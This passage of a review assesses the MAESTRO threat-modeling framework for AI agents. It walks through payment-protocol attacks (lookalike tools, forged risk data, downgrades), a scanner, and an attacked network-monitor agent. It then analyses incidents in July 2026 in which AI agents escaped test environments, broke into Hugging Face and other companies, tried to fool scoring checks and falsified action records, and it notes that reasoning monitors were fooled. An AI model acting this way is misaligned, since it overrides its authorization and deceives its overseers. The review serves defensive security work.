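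Because the formula is a plain average, a dangerous flaw can get a modest score if it has little to do with the agent. Reusing a signed mandate, for example, has a CVSS score of 8.9, higher than context poisoning's. But its agentic score is only 4 in a system with one agent per side, so its final score is 6.3. If several agents could use the mandate at once, the final score rises to 6.7, which is still Medium. Even a flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10 would be Medium if its agentic score were 4.

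OWASP had already changed the formula in version 0.8, released in March 2026. CVSS is now the minimum, before any credit for defenses, and the agentic features can only raise it:

AIVSS = CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (agentic score ÷ 10) × 0.97

With the same inputs, mandate reuse would score 9.3 and become Critical. Version 0.8 also revised some of the ten features, so a proper reassessment might change the score slightly, but could not bring it below 8.9. The count of eight High threats depends on a formula that OWASP had already replaced when the study appeared. The Medium rating is not a good reason for a company to put off fixing mandate reuse.

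### The demonstrations

The researchers built test systems for all five architectures and demonstrated five attacks, which together cover every High threat.

| Demonstration | High threats and their layers | Weakness it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The overpriced camera | Reworded instructions (L1); poisoned context (L1); manipulated tool arguments (L3) | A prompt, not code, decides when to raise an alarm |
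| Misuse of a wallet's tools | Confusion between tools (L3); confusion about the caller's role (L3) | Shared tools don't establish who is answering or asking |
| Theft of another store's payment tokens | Failure to separate merchants' data (L6) | A shared store of approvals doesn't record which merchant each belongs to |
| Protocol downgrade | A false AP2 identifier (L7) | The agent accepts a near match and an older version |
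| False risk data | Poisoned risk data (L6) | Verifiers trust unsigned information from the agent |

Half of the threats rated High don't involve tricking a model, so someone who looked only for prompt injection would miss the last three attacks in the table.

In the attack on a wallet's tools, two competing camera stores use the same payments platform. One store runs a tool with almost the same name as the official pricing tool, and some shopping agents call it by mistake. The lookalike tool returns correct prices, so nobody notices, but each request reveals details of a live purchase to the store. The store then uses those details to call tools reserved for the Credential Provider, which accepts the calls because they arrive through a legitimate channel. The attack requires both steps. The proposed defense ties each tool name to one server and requires a signature on each call that identifies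 the caller and its role.

The token theft also happens on a shared platform. The Credential Provider looks up approvals by transaction without checking that the merchant asking is part of that transaction, so a small merchant can obtain a token that belongs to a rival's customer. The logs record only that the platform issued it. To prevent this, the platform would record the merchant with each approval and release it only to that merchant.

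In the downgrade attack, the attacker intervenes before the purchase, while the agent is looking for a merchant. The attacker offers a service that supports only version 0.1 and has an AP2 identifier that closely resembles the correct one. The agent then continues without version 0.2's protection against replay. Requiring the identifier to match exactly would stop this, provided the agent abandons the purchase when the match fails.

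In the final attack, a fraudster with a stolen card runs their own Shopping Agent, which falsely reports to the verifiers that the purchase is low risk and that the cardholder has already passed an extra identity check. The Credential Provider releases the payment credential, and the processor skips the real check. The researchers recommend that verifiers accept risk information only if it is signed and comes from an approved source, such as the Trusted Surface.

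This attack has the clearest link to existing software. In Google's reference code for AP2, the Shopping Agent fills in the risk data, and no verifier checks where it came from. But Google's code covers only part of the protocol, so the researchers had to supply the rest, choosing both the designs and the weaknesses for their test systems. A company that avoided those weaknesses would not be vulnerable in the same way.

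The demonstrations show that the attacks behind all eight threats work when their conditions hold, but it is unknown how many companies will create those conditions. The tests covered only AP2, not the card networks or banks that might have caught some of the fraudulent payments. AP2 may also change, because its developers are still standardizing it through working groups at FIDO, an industry association.

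### Comparison with STRIDE-GPT

The researchers also tested whether a STRIDE-based analysis would produce the same threats. They used STRIDE-GPT, a program that gives a language model a description of a system and prompts it for threats in the six STRIDE categories. They ran it with GPT-5.3 once for each architecture. The descriptions covered AP2's roles, mandates and security goals but left out MAESTRO's terms and the catalog's threats.

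The five runs produced 124 threat scenarios. Another model, GPT-5.5, then compared each of the 48 catalog entries with all 124 scenarios, and could combine several scenarios to match one entry.

| Result | Catalog threats |
|---|---|
| Fully covered by STRIDE-GPT | 19 |
| Partly covered | 13 |
| Not found | 16 |

STRIDE-GPT fully or partly identified two thirds of the threats in the catalog. It did best on authority spoofing, missing one threat in nine, and worst on accountability, missing four in seven. All 124 of its scenarios matched a threat in the catalog, so it added no new ones.

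The researchers checked every full or partial match by hand and changed only one, from full to partial. They didn't check the 16 misses in the same way. Two outside specialists reviewed them and, after resolving one disagreement, judged all 16 to be valid threats that didn't duplicate the matched ones. But the specialists received the catalog and the AP2 documents, not STRIDE-GPT's scenarios, so they could not have noticed any match the model had missed.

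The comparison is also uneven. The researchers had studied AP2 closely, organized their findings and built attacks, while STRIDE-GPT ran once per architecture, with no analyst to question or extend its answers. STRIDE-GPT missed 16 threats, so using it this way would not have been enough for AP2, but the comparison can't show whether the difference came from MAESTRO or from the extra work. The Cloud Security Alliance's automated MAESTRO tool would have been a closer match for STRIDE-GPT, but the researchers left it out because it uses the same framework as their catalog.

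### Agreement on the scores

One person had assigned all the original AIVSS scores, so the researchers recruited eight raters from universities and companies to test whether others would reach the same results. The test covered 25 threats, five from each family. Everyone rated the same five threats, plus one of two sets of ten, for a total of 120 ratings. The raters practiced on two examples and then worked alone. For each threat, they filled in eleven CVSS measures and the ten agentic features, which the researchers used to calculate its severity.

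The resulting severity matched the original in 111 of 120 ratings, or 92.5 percent. Pairs of raters who scored the same threat agreed on its severity 92.3 percent of the time.

Simple percentages can be misleading here because, if most threats are Medium, two people who always answered "Medium" would often agree without thinking about any of them. The researchers therefore used two statistics that adjust for chance, where 1 means perfect agreement. Both give partial credit when raters are only one severity level apart. Gwet's AC2 was 0.984 (95 percent confidence interval 0.963 to 1.000), and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.802 (0.520 to 0.978). AC2 was well above the 0.61 threshold the researchers had set for it, but the interval for alpha extends below that value.

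The raters agreed well, but they were only rating threats that someone else had found, with the architecture already chosen and the layers already assigned. Their agreement on severity also doesn't make the formula correct. They could all give mandate reuse the same inputs and get Medium with version 0.5 but Critical with version 0.8.

### The scanner

The researchers turned the catalog into a scanner for developers building AP2 systems. It identifies which architecture and roles a system uses, selects the threats that could apply, and checks for them in three ways. A passive check examines code and settings. A comparison check uses a language model to look for differences in how the roles describe the same purchase, such as one role signing a restriction that another ignores. An adversarial check sends attacks to a temporary copy of the system.

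They tested these checks separately and together, running each version five times on four of their test architectures. The table gives the average share of planted threats that the scanner found.

| Architecture | Threats tested | All checks | Passive only | Comparison only | Adversarial only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2, separate tools | 5 | 80% | 60% | 0% | 36% |
| A3, several agents | 5 | 60% | 40% | 20% | 8% |
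| A4, marketplace | 2 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| A5, shared tools | 6 | 100% | 83% | 87% | 17% |

With all three checks, the scanner found 14 of the 18 cases. Each check found at least one threat that the other two missed in every run, which is a good reason to keep all three. The passive check found many of the cases, and it takes the least compute to repeat because it doesn't need a language model.

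The scanner had trouble with the kind of manipulation in the camera example. It detected poisoned context in the marketplace and shared-tool systems but never in the multi-agent system, and the camera attack uses a design that includes multiple agents. The adversarial check missed poisoned context in all three systems. That gap is serious because the researchers argue that finding flaws in a model's reasoning requires adversarial tests. The evaluation did not include two of the High threats, the reworded instructions and the failure to separate merchants' data.

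The percentages also leave out false alarms. A scanner that reported every threat in every system would score 100 percent, but developers would soon stop reading its reports. The researchers propose running their scanner on public AP2 systems once these exist, which would better show how often it misses real flaws or reports nonexistent ones.

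## What does it reveal about agents that have been built and run?

The AP2 researchers built the systems they attacked and chose the weaknesses in them. Analysts have also applied MAESTRO to agents' source code, to a working network monitor, and to the incidents of July 2026, in which AI models left their test environments and broke into other organizations' computers.

### TITO: scanning an agent's code

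TITO (Threat In and Threat Out) is an open-source program that looks for threats in source code without running it. Its creator, the security engineer Steven Leath, worked with Huang to add MAESTRO's layers. According to Leath and Huang, the earlier version reported real flaws but not the language model's role in them. For example, it might warn that an attacker could tamper with a database query without reporting that a model had supplied the query's contents after reading a user's message.

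The scanner now works roughly as follows:

1. It lists the system's assets, such as databases, secret keys and network connections, and the data flows between them.
2. It looks for code that is typical of agents, including calls to a language model, lists of tools, the agent's loop, memory, and channels between agents. It assigns these to MAESTRO layers.
3. It classifies threats with STRIDE-LM, a version of STRIDE with a seventh category for lateral movement.
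4. For each threat, it traces where the data came from, which actions the data can influence, and which layers lie between them.

Leath and Huang demonstrated TITO on what they call a representative agent, with tools for running commands, handling files, browsing the web, querying a database and sending notifications. TITO found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats in about three seconds.

The most useful result was an attack path through the whole agent. The agent passes a user's message to the model without checking it. The code that runs the tools then acts on the requests in the model's reply without checking whether the model should be allowed to make them. An attacker who gets the model to follow malicious instructions can therefore run commands on the server, read and change the database, and send data out. The agent also saves its conversations, so the instructions could affect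 later sessions.

Four of the nine threats, each rated medium, involved data passing between components without a check. A reviewer might accept any one of them as a minor weakness, but together they mean there is no check anywhere between the user and the database.

The threat with the highest rating is less convincing. TITO reported a critical exposure because the agent sent its OpenAI key to an outside address in the header of a web request. Software normally identifies itself to OpenAI this way. Unless the address belonged to someone other than OpenAI, which Leath and Huang don't suggest, the agent was using its key correctly.

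#### What the scanner can't see

TITO concentrates on L1 to L3, where most of the evidence is in the code. The higher layers depend on facts that a code scanner can't detect, such as how the company has set up its servers and what its monitoring records. Yet Leath and Huang trace the main attack path from L1 through L3 to L4. TITO can detect that the agent is able to run a command, but the harm depends on whether the server confines that command to a sealed container with nothing valuable inside, which TITO can't determine.

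The path also uses L4 differently from Huang's original framework. Leath and Huang describe L4 as the point where tools affect outside systems, but Huang's original L4 contains servers and containers, and he lists tool misuse under L7.

Taint analysis is an established technique that follows untrusted data from where it enters a program to where it could do damage. TITO's important addition is to treat the model's output as untrusted too. A scanner could apply that rule without dividing the system into seven layers. TITO has a setting that turns on the MAESTRO analysis, so Leath and Huang could have scanned the same code with and without it and compared the results, but they don't report doing so. They also don't report a false-positive rate or a comparison with another scanner or a human reviewer.

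The rate of false alarms matters because Leath and Huang want developers to run TITO on every proposed change and block any change with a critical threat. After scanning dozens of agents, they write that every agent with tools has critical findings because of how such agents work. If so, scanning the whole program would block every change, even harmless ones. A second mode in TITO avoids this by reporting only the threats that a change introduces or alters.

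The volume of advice could also be a problem. TITO produced 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent, though it ranks them by how many threats they address. In this case, encryption and better handling of secrets addressed nearly half of the threats. Leath and Huang report that teams using the tool add more checks between layers, but they provide no figures.

### A network monitor under attack

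In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) of Texas Tech University built and then attacked a working agent that monitors a computer network for trouble. The agent records traffic, measures delays, and passes the results to a language model, which explains anything unusual and suggests a response. Staff follow the agent's work on a dashboard. A separate module uses a file of past attacks to adjust the agent's settings, such as how long each recording lasts.

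The researchers listed ten threats to the agent. They rated each threat's likelihood, impact and exploitability from 1 to 3, then multiplied the ratings for a score from 1 to 27. They also assigned each threat a main layer in both a threat map and a risk matrix, but the layers differ for four of the ten threats.

| Threat | Layer in the map | Layer in the matrix | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | L4 | L4 | 27 |
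| Manipulated reasoning | L1 | L1 | 18 |
| Exploited planning | L3 | L3 | 18 |
| Exploitation between agents | L7 | L3 | 18 |
| Manipulated instructions | L7 | L3 | 12 |
| Manipulated memory | L1 | L3 | 12 |
| Harmful use of critical systems | L4 | L4 | 12 |
| Supply chain compromise | L6 | L2 | 12 |
| Manipulated goals | L3 | L3 | 9 |
| Poisoned knowledge base | L2 | L2 | 9 |

#### The two attacks

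For the first attack, the researchers replayed recorded traffic from a denial-of-service attack at 10,000 packets a second. The dashboard normally updated every seven or eight seconds, but during the attack the interval grew to more than 13 seconds. They also write that it grew about 13 times, which would mean a delay of a minute and a half, but timestamps in their published log are only about 12 seconds apart, so the smaller figure is probably right. The effect is modest, and a flood of traffic could also slow a monitoring program that didn't use a language model.

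The second attack depended more on the agent's design. The researchers added 20 false reports of serious attacks to the history file. The settings module responded as if the network were in great danger and made the recordings longer than the normal 34 seconds or so. The resulting files were so large that the agent took longer to detect problems and put a heavy load on the processor and memory. False data (L2) had caused the settings module (L3) to choose settings that strained the machine (L4).

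This is a cross-layer chain in a running system, and it required no changes to the agent's code. But the researchers edited the history file by hand, so their test shows what could happen after an attacker gained access to the file, not how the attacker would gain it.

#### Whether MAESTRO led to the attacks

Choosing attacks by risk score could have led the researchers to the first attack, because resource exhaustion scored highest, but would have led them away from the second. They classed the second as a poisoned knowledge base, which tied for the lowest score because they had rated it hard to exploit. After trying it, they called it a low-effort attack but left the original rating unchanged. Raising its exploitability from 1 to 3 would raise its score from 9 to 27, level with resource exhaustion.

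The idea of attacking the agent's memory probably didn't come from Huang's original lists either, since they leave memory out.

Zambare and colleagues conclude that their results verify MAESTRO as a practical way to map threats. The attacks show that their prototype was vulnerable, but the researchers didn't compare MAESTRO with an ordinary review, so the tests can't show whether it found anything that such a review would have missed. They recommend isolating the agent's memory and checking its plans before it acts, but they don't report repeating the attacks with those defenses. They also ran the prototype on a single machine and didn't test exploitation between agents, which had one of the higher scores.

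### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. Both companies had turned off some of their usual safeguards for these tests, because refusals would have hidden how well the models could hack.

#### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. A model proves it has succeeded by retrieving secret data called a flag. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. Agents found a previously unknown flaw in the service, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

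Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an automated attack that reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events in the attack and found no tampering with its public models. It reported the attack to law enforcement but did not yet know who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, traces the events back to May.

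| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin leaving each other notes in the package service. Some reach the internet. |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator access to the service. An alert follows, but the on-call staff let the evaluation continue. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity makes the service crash. After a second alert, OpenAI takes the service offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
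| 7–9 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. Agents create a new message board and find another way to the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and download four private code repositories. |
| 19–20 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to investigate. It connects its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. |

ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, and some of them may be impossible. These tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks, and it had trained the main model involved to be highly persistent.

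Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Within hours of creating the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. They held back from submitting them because they believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained the flags. Much of their joint work went into finding ways to fool this check, which OpenAI had never built, as far as METR could tell. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI says they did it to steal the answers.

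METR's account is the most detailed independent evidence on the agents' motives, but the investigators relied heavily on AI to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report.

#### Anthropic's models and the open network

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs, six of which led to break-ins at three organizations. In every case, Claude's prompt described a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment of an outside partner, Irregular, was connected to the internet by mistake.

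The model that published the invented Python package caused one of the three incidents. In another, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude attacked the real company, obtaining credentials and access to several hundred rows of its data. In the third, a model that couldn't reach its target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

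The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real and kept attacking it. Claude Mythos 5, which published the package, noticed that it might be on the internet but then convinced itself that it wasn't. An internal research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, meaning that the test setup was more at fault than the models' inclinations.

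OpenAI reported that a misconfigured test environment at Irregular had let its models reach the internet too.

### Huang's reading of the incidents

Huang published his analysis on 13 August, before OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation appeared. He mapped both cases onto MAESTRO and found that each involved all seven layers, but he thought their causes were very different.

Huang wrote that OpenAI's models understood their situation and broke through the infrastructure (L4) because they were pursuing a high score instead of the intended task (L1). In Anthropic's case, the infrastructure was misconfigured (L4), the test prompt described it falsely (L5), and the model believed the prompt (L1). He called the first an alignment failure and the second an operations failure, and warned that companies that confused the two would spend money on the wrong repairs. A company that responded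 to Anthropic's incidents only with alignment research might leave its network open, while one that responded to OpenAI's only by repairing software would still have a model that looked for ways out.

#### The false prompt and the open network

Huang's main example of a cross-layer threat is the contradiction between the prompt and the network in Anthropic's tests. An engineer who checked only the infrastructure would find a container with the wrong network settings, and a reviewer who checked only the prompt would find an incorrect sentence. Either mistake could look minor. Together, they meant that a model instructed to attack was connected to a live network and told that nothing on it was real. Huang argues that a prompt can describe a restriction but can't enforce it.

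This explains how the harm happened and why the network error was so serious. But the network error mattered more for prevention, because if the engineer had closed the network, the prompt would have been accurate and the models could not have reached the real companies. An ordinary check of L4 would have been enough to prevent the harm, even if nobody had read the prompt.

Correcting only the prompt might not have worked. Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had identified as real, assuming it was part of the exercise. Anthropic later reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer evidence that the environment was real. Mythos 5 more readily acknowledged that it might cause harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better to clues about permission, and attacked much less often when the transcript suggested that nobody had authorized the attack.

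None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. This omission may have mattered as much as the false statement about the internet, at least for Opus 4.7.

#### Why the map doesn't separate the cases

Huang marked all seven layers as involved in both cases, so the markings can't distinguish them. His descriptions of what went wrong in each layer do differ. For example, he described L4 as "exploited" in one case and "misconfigured" in the other. He got those descriptions from accounts of the incidents, and an investigator could have reached the same conclusion without MAESTRO.

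In its July disclosure, Anthropic had already contrasted OpenAI's models, which escaped by exploiting an unknown flaw, with its own, which used an open connection. It also classed its own incidents mainly as operational failures. Huang quotes this assessment and agrees with it, so his finding does not independently support it.

Anthropic changed its view in a later alignment assessment, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. It found two kinds of misalignment, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. In biased reasoning, the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. For example, when Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, they were much more likely to recognize a real system than the model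 had been during the incident. In recklessness, the models were willing to risk harm to finish a task.

The reassessment also weakens Huang's hopeful view of the research model that stopped. He described it as an existing example of the right behavior, which developers could train other models to follow. But when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the transcript, it continued the attack most of the time.

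New details about OpenAI's case, which Huang wrote involved no misconfiguration, also make the contrast less clear. OpenAI had given the same package service credentials to agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other, and the agents used these to set up their first message board without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI had also given many of them tasks that may have been impossible. And although the agents knew that Hugging Face was real, they were wrong about how OpenAI would score them.

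The two cases still differ in that OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier and worked together in large numbers, while each of Anthropic's models worked alone and found the network already open. But both cases now seem to combine poor operations with misaligned behavior, so Huang's separate labels for them are too simple.

#### Errors and omissions in the analysis

Huang's account mostly agrees with the companies' own, but some details are wrong. He wrote that three of Anthropic's runs reached real systems, when the company had reported six. He also wrote that OpenAI's models found eight flaws in the package service while getting to the internet. Willison (2026), a programmer who followed the case, pointed out that eight is the number of flaws credited to OpenAI in the release notes for the repaired version. OpenAI had explained in July that the models used one unknown flaw to reach the internet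 and identified others during the company's review.

A more serious problem is Huang's claim that neither company's evaluation monitoring had noticed anything. This fits Anthropic, which found its incidents by searching old records, but OpenAI's first statement credited its own security team with discovering the unusual activity. OpenAI's technical report shows that a security alert on 27 June led staff to the evaluation and the message board, and that they decided the test could continue, so the monitoring worked but the response was inadequate. MAESTRO would put missing a signal and responding inadequately to one in the same layer, L5, although the first requires better detection and the second requires clearer rules about when to stop a test.

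Huang's article also leaves out the message board, although Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, had summarized OpenAI's public talk about it on 7 August, six days before the article appeared. The omission is surprising because interaction between agents was one of Huang's reasons for creating MAESTRO.

An analyst could have used MAESTRO to look for this problem before the tests began. A package service where agents can leave files works much like the shared memory that the playbook warns about, and an analyst who asked which accounts and services the agents shared would have found it. Foreseeing that hundreds of agents would organize an attack through it would still have taken some imagination.

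Huang also anticipated some of what METR found. The original threat lists include manipulated test results and false monitoring data in L5. METR reported that agents researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors used.

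These matches are easier to see afterwards, when an analyst knows which entries to look for. Neither company's account indicates that anyone had applied MAESTRO to the test environments beforehand. A stronger test would be to give analysts the original designs without telling them what happened, and see whether they prioritized the shared package service and the unchecked network connection.

#### Huang's proposed controls

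Huang recommends five checks on any test or agent with access to tools:

- Before each run, confirm that the agent's container can't reach the internet except where the task requires it.
- Generate the prompt and the network rules from a single file, so that they can't contradict each other.
- Keep monitoring active even when testing a model without its usual safeguards, and stop the run automatically if the agent does something forbidden.
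- Don't let the agent open accounts, make payments or publish software unless the task requires it.
- Make sure that fictional companies, websites and software packages don't share names with real ones.

The first two would probably have prevented all of Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic also believes that properly isolating the environments would have prevented them. The fourth would have been another obstacle for the model that published the Python package.

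Huang also claims that the two cheapest controls would have stopped most of the attack by OpenAI's agents. The evidence for this is weaker, because OpenAI's containers already lacked direct internet access and a simple connection test might have found nothing wrong. The test would not have revealed an unknown flaw in the package service.

Automatic stopping would have been more useful there. Huang argues that the system should stop a run first and alert a person afterwards. On 27 June OpenAI's system detected agents scanning its network, but the run continued because the system left it to staff to stop it. An automatic stop would have interrupted that run almost two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, though it would not have fixed the package service or changed what the models had learned in training.

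The companies' later tests also give some support to Huang's advice to keep monitoring separate from the model's other safeguards. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior seen in its incidents. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. Both companies were testing their own monitors, against attacks their developers already knew about.

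The type of monitor matters too. Anthropic also tried monitors that read the models' reasoning after a run, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's argument that it was in a simulation persuaded them as well. Most of Huang's proposed triggers depend on actions, such as connecting to an unapproved address or uploading a package, so a model couldn't avoid them with a convincing explanation.

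## Do analysts agree with each other, and does MAESTRO find more than STRIDE?

Huang marked all seven layers as involved in both July incidents, so readers can't use his labels to tell the two cases apart. Most analysts assign a threat to one layer or a few, but they often choose different layers for the same kind of threat.

### Three threats and their layers

Three threats come up in many MAESTRO analyses: tool misuse, poisoned or false descriptions of tools and agents, and stolen credentials.

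Besides the analyses of A2A, MCP and AP2, two others cover some of these threats. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of MCP in which the model writes one program that calls all the tools it needs, instead of requesting them one at a time. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, analyzes an agent that books business flights.

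| Threat | Analysis | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | Huang's original list | L7 |
| | MAESTRO playbook | L3 and cross-layer |
| | Bishop Fox | L7 in a list; L6 and L4 in examples |
| Poisoned or false description | Huang's original list | L7 |
| | Huang and Habler | L3 |
| | Habler and colleagues | L1 and L2 if poisoned; L3 and L4 if forged |
| | Felendler and colleagues | L2 in one passage, L3 in another |
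| | *Beyond the Mandate* | L7 |
| Stolen credentials | Huang's original list | L7 |
| | Huang and Habler | L6, and L3 when used for impersonation |
| | Habler and colleagues | L3, L4, L6 and L7 |
| | Bishop Fox | L4 |
| | MAESTRO playbook | L4, L6, L7 and cross-layer |

The analyses do not all agree on a layer for any of the threats. Some of the variation is reasonable, because the analysts studied different systems, and a forged Agent Card is a different problem from a genuine one that contains malicious instructions.

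Analysts also contradict themselves. Bishop Fox describes a booking agent with so much access that it could alter travel approvals, and assigns the problem to L6 in one example and L4 in the next. Felendler and colleagues list tool metadata under L2, then put it in L3 a paragraph later. Two of them, Gandhi and Shabtai, also worked on *Beyond the Mandate*, which puts poisoned tool descriptions in L7.

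The poisoned card for a car rental agent shows how this happens. An outside company publishes the card (L7), it arrives as data (L2), the A2A software processes it (L3), and the model follows the card's instructions (L1). Each label describes a real part of the attack. Huang's original framework has no rule for choosing among them, which is why the AP2 researchers wrote their own.

The MAESTRO playbook deals with the problem by allowing each threat to have several labels. Its matrix maps OWASP's fifteen threats to the seven layers and a cross-layer column, and marks each match as primary or secondary. Fourteen of the threats have more than one mark. The analyst works through the matrix and considers each threat at every relevant layer, so the labels become a list of places to look. This works well for a team working alone, but two teams' reports are comparable only if both use the same matrix.

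#### When the label matters

A team that has found a threat can often fix it without deciding which layer it belongs to. Huang and Habler put stolen credentials in L6 and recommend using a secure key management service and keeping credentials out of the code. Bishop Fox puts stolen keys in L4 and gives nearly the same advice.

The label matters more when software uses it to select threats. In *MAESTRO*, Esperón (2025) describes how IriusRisk, a commercial threat-modeling tool made by his employer, does this. The user selects the layers that fit each component, and IriusRisk adds the threats for those layers. In his example, a language model belongs to L1, L2, L5 and L6. He lists tool misuse under L7, so IriusRisk would probably not suggest it for that model. The threat could still appear under another component, but only if the user had assigned that component to L7.

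Layer labels also affect conclusions about where the risk lies. Felendler and colleagues identify sixteen kinds of attack on the code-writing form of MCP. They argue that weaknesses in ordinary MCP often appear in L1, while the new form raises significant concerns in L3 and L6. They advise relying less on filtering what the model reads and more on confining and watching the program it writes. This advice is sensible whatever the labels, since malicious text from a tool can end up in code that a computer runs. The claim that the threats have moved between layers is weaker, because it depends on labels the study applies inconsistently.

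A manager comparing two suppliers' reports could be misled in the same way. If one supplier followed Huang's original list, it would put all three of the table's threats under L7, and the marketplace would look like the problem. A supplier that followed the playbook would put tool misuse under L3, so its framework might look weak instead. Responsibility can also be unclear. If the infrastructure team handles L4 and the compliance team handles L6, each may assume that the other is protecting the agent's keys.

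None of these analyses measures how often people assign a threat to the same layer. The raters in the AP2 study agreed closely on severity, but the researchers had assigned the layers for them. A simple, direct test would be to have several analysts independently assign the same threats to layers.

### Bishop Fox's case for using both methods

A STRIDE diagram normally gives each part of a system one of four roles: a process that does work, a data store, a data flow, or an actor outside the system. Bishop Fox argues that STRIDE breaks down for agents because an agent can have all four roles. The booking agent runs as a process, remembers information, passes it between systems and makes decisions as a person would. One part of the company may trust it as an insider while another should treat it as a possible attacker.

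Bishop Fox concludes that some agents don't need MAESTRO. In its first example, the booking agent only looks up approved vendors and travel profiles in an internal database. STRIDE is enough there, because replacing the agent with an ordinary program would barely change the threats.

In the second example, the agent can also contact airlines, read company policies and use the approval system. Bishop Fox goes through the seven layers and finds several threats. For example, text planted in a vendor's file could make the agent favor that vendor (L2), and an airline's reply could contain instructions to skip the approval step (L7).

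The third example combines the methods by adding actors and trust boundaries to the diagram. One of the actors is an airline that moves part of its price from the ticket into fees, so that the agent picks an expensive flight while appearing to choose the cheapest. STRIDE has no obvious category for this, because the airline hasn't impersonated anyone, altered any data or gained any permissions. Huang's goal manipulation (L7) is a closer match, but the example appears in the discussion of who might want to influence the agent, not in the layer-by-layer review.

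The argument about roles is less damaging to STRIDE than it sounds. Analysts who follow Microsoft's usual scheme already check a process for all six kinds of threat, and they can draw an agent twice, once as a process and once as an actor. The argument is still useful as a reminder to ask what the agent might do to other parts of the system. Bishop Fox reports that some organizations start with that question by treating their own agents as insider threats.

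Bishop Fox recommends STRIDE for a broad view of the system and MAESTRO for a closer look at the AI. Its example of the agent with write access to the approval database counts as an L4 problem in MAESTRO and as tampering in STRIDE. Bishop Fox never applies STRIDE alone to the more complex booking agent, so its article doesn't show which threats STRIDE would have missed.

### Complexity and usefulness

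In *Decoding Mastro*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Security Table, Tarandach, Coles and Romeo discussed Huang's post and compared MAESTRO with STRIDE and PASTA. They considered MAESTRO's structure, whether developers would find it too complex, and how useful it would be in practice.

As described above, MAESTRO repeats threats across layers and has no rule for deciding where each one belongs. Its complexity is also a reasonable concern. A developer can memorize STRIDE's six categories, while Huang's original lists have fifty entries and the playbook's full process has ten phases.

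Developers can produce a minimal threat model in 30 minutes with the playbook's quickstart guide. Those who run the full process with Claude Code still have to describe the system's components, data flows, trust zones and most valuable assets, which is hard for someone who doesn't know the system well. They would have to do this work with any framework. The automated version also sends everything the user enters to Anthropic, which some companies may not allow for details of their own security.

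*ATAG* (2025), which proposes assessing agents with attack graphs (maps of the steps an attacker could take), calls MAESTRO and OWASP's agent threat model promising, but says such frameworks are still evolving and often emphasize high-level models over operational practice.

Leath and Huang responded to the complexity by building MAESTRO's layers into a code scanner. The scanner traces how untrusted text can influence a model's actions, which gives a developer something specific to fix, but its 204 recommendations for one agent could bring the complexity back. The newsletter Resilient Cyber also describes MAESTRO as helpful for thinking about agent systems, though this is a practitioner's opinion rather than a measurement.

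In a later episode of The Security Table, *Don't Bury the Model T*, the hosts thought security teams needed to better understand the threat modeling methods they already had. They rejected the idea that unpredictable AI systems need an entirely new kind of threat modeling.

MAESTRO's supporters mostly don't ask anyone to abandon those methods. Esperón writes that MAESTRO extends STRIDE rather than replacing it. The playbook recommends STRIDE first and MAESTRO second for a comprehensive review of a company's security. The practical disagreement is therefore about whether the second review finds enough to justify the time. The playbook's *Overview* says that a layer-by-layer analysis of anything more complex than a simple model call will reveal threats that traditional methods miss, but it cites no test.

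Supporters also disagree about what STRIDE misses. Huang wrote that it lacks the scope to address data poisoning and other attacks on machine learning, but *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* says that methods based on STRIDE have concentrated on those attacks and neglected malicious web pages and misused tools. Both criticisms could be right about particular analyses, because the results depend heavily on what the analyst already knows.

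### A STRIDE study of MCP

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies STRIDE to MCP without using MAESTRO's layers. It divides an MCP system into five parts and lists 57 threats. The first author is Charoes Huang of the New York Institute of Technology, not Ken Huang.

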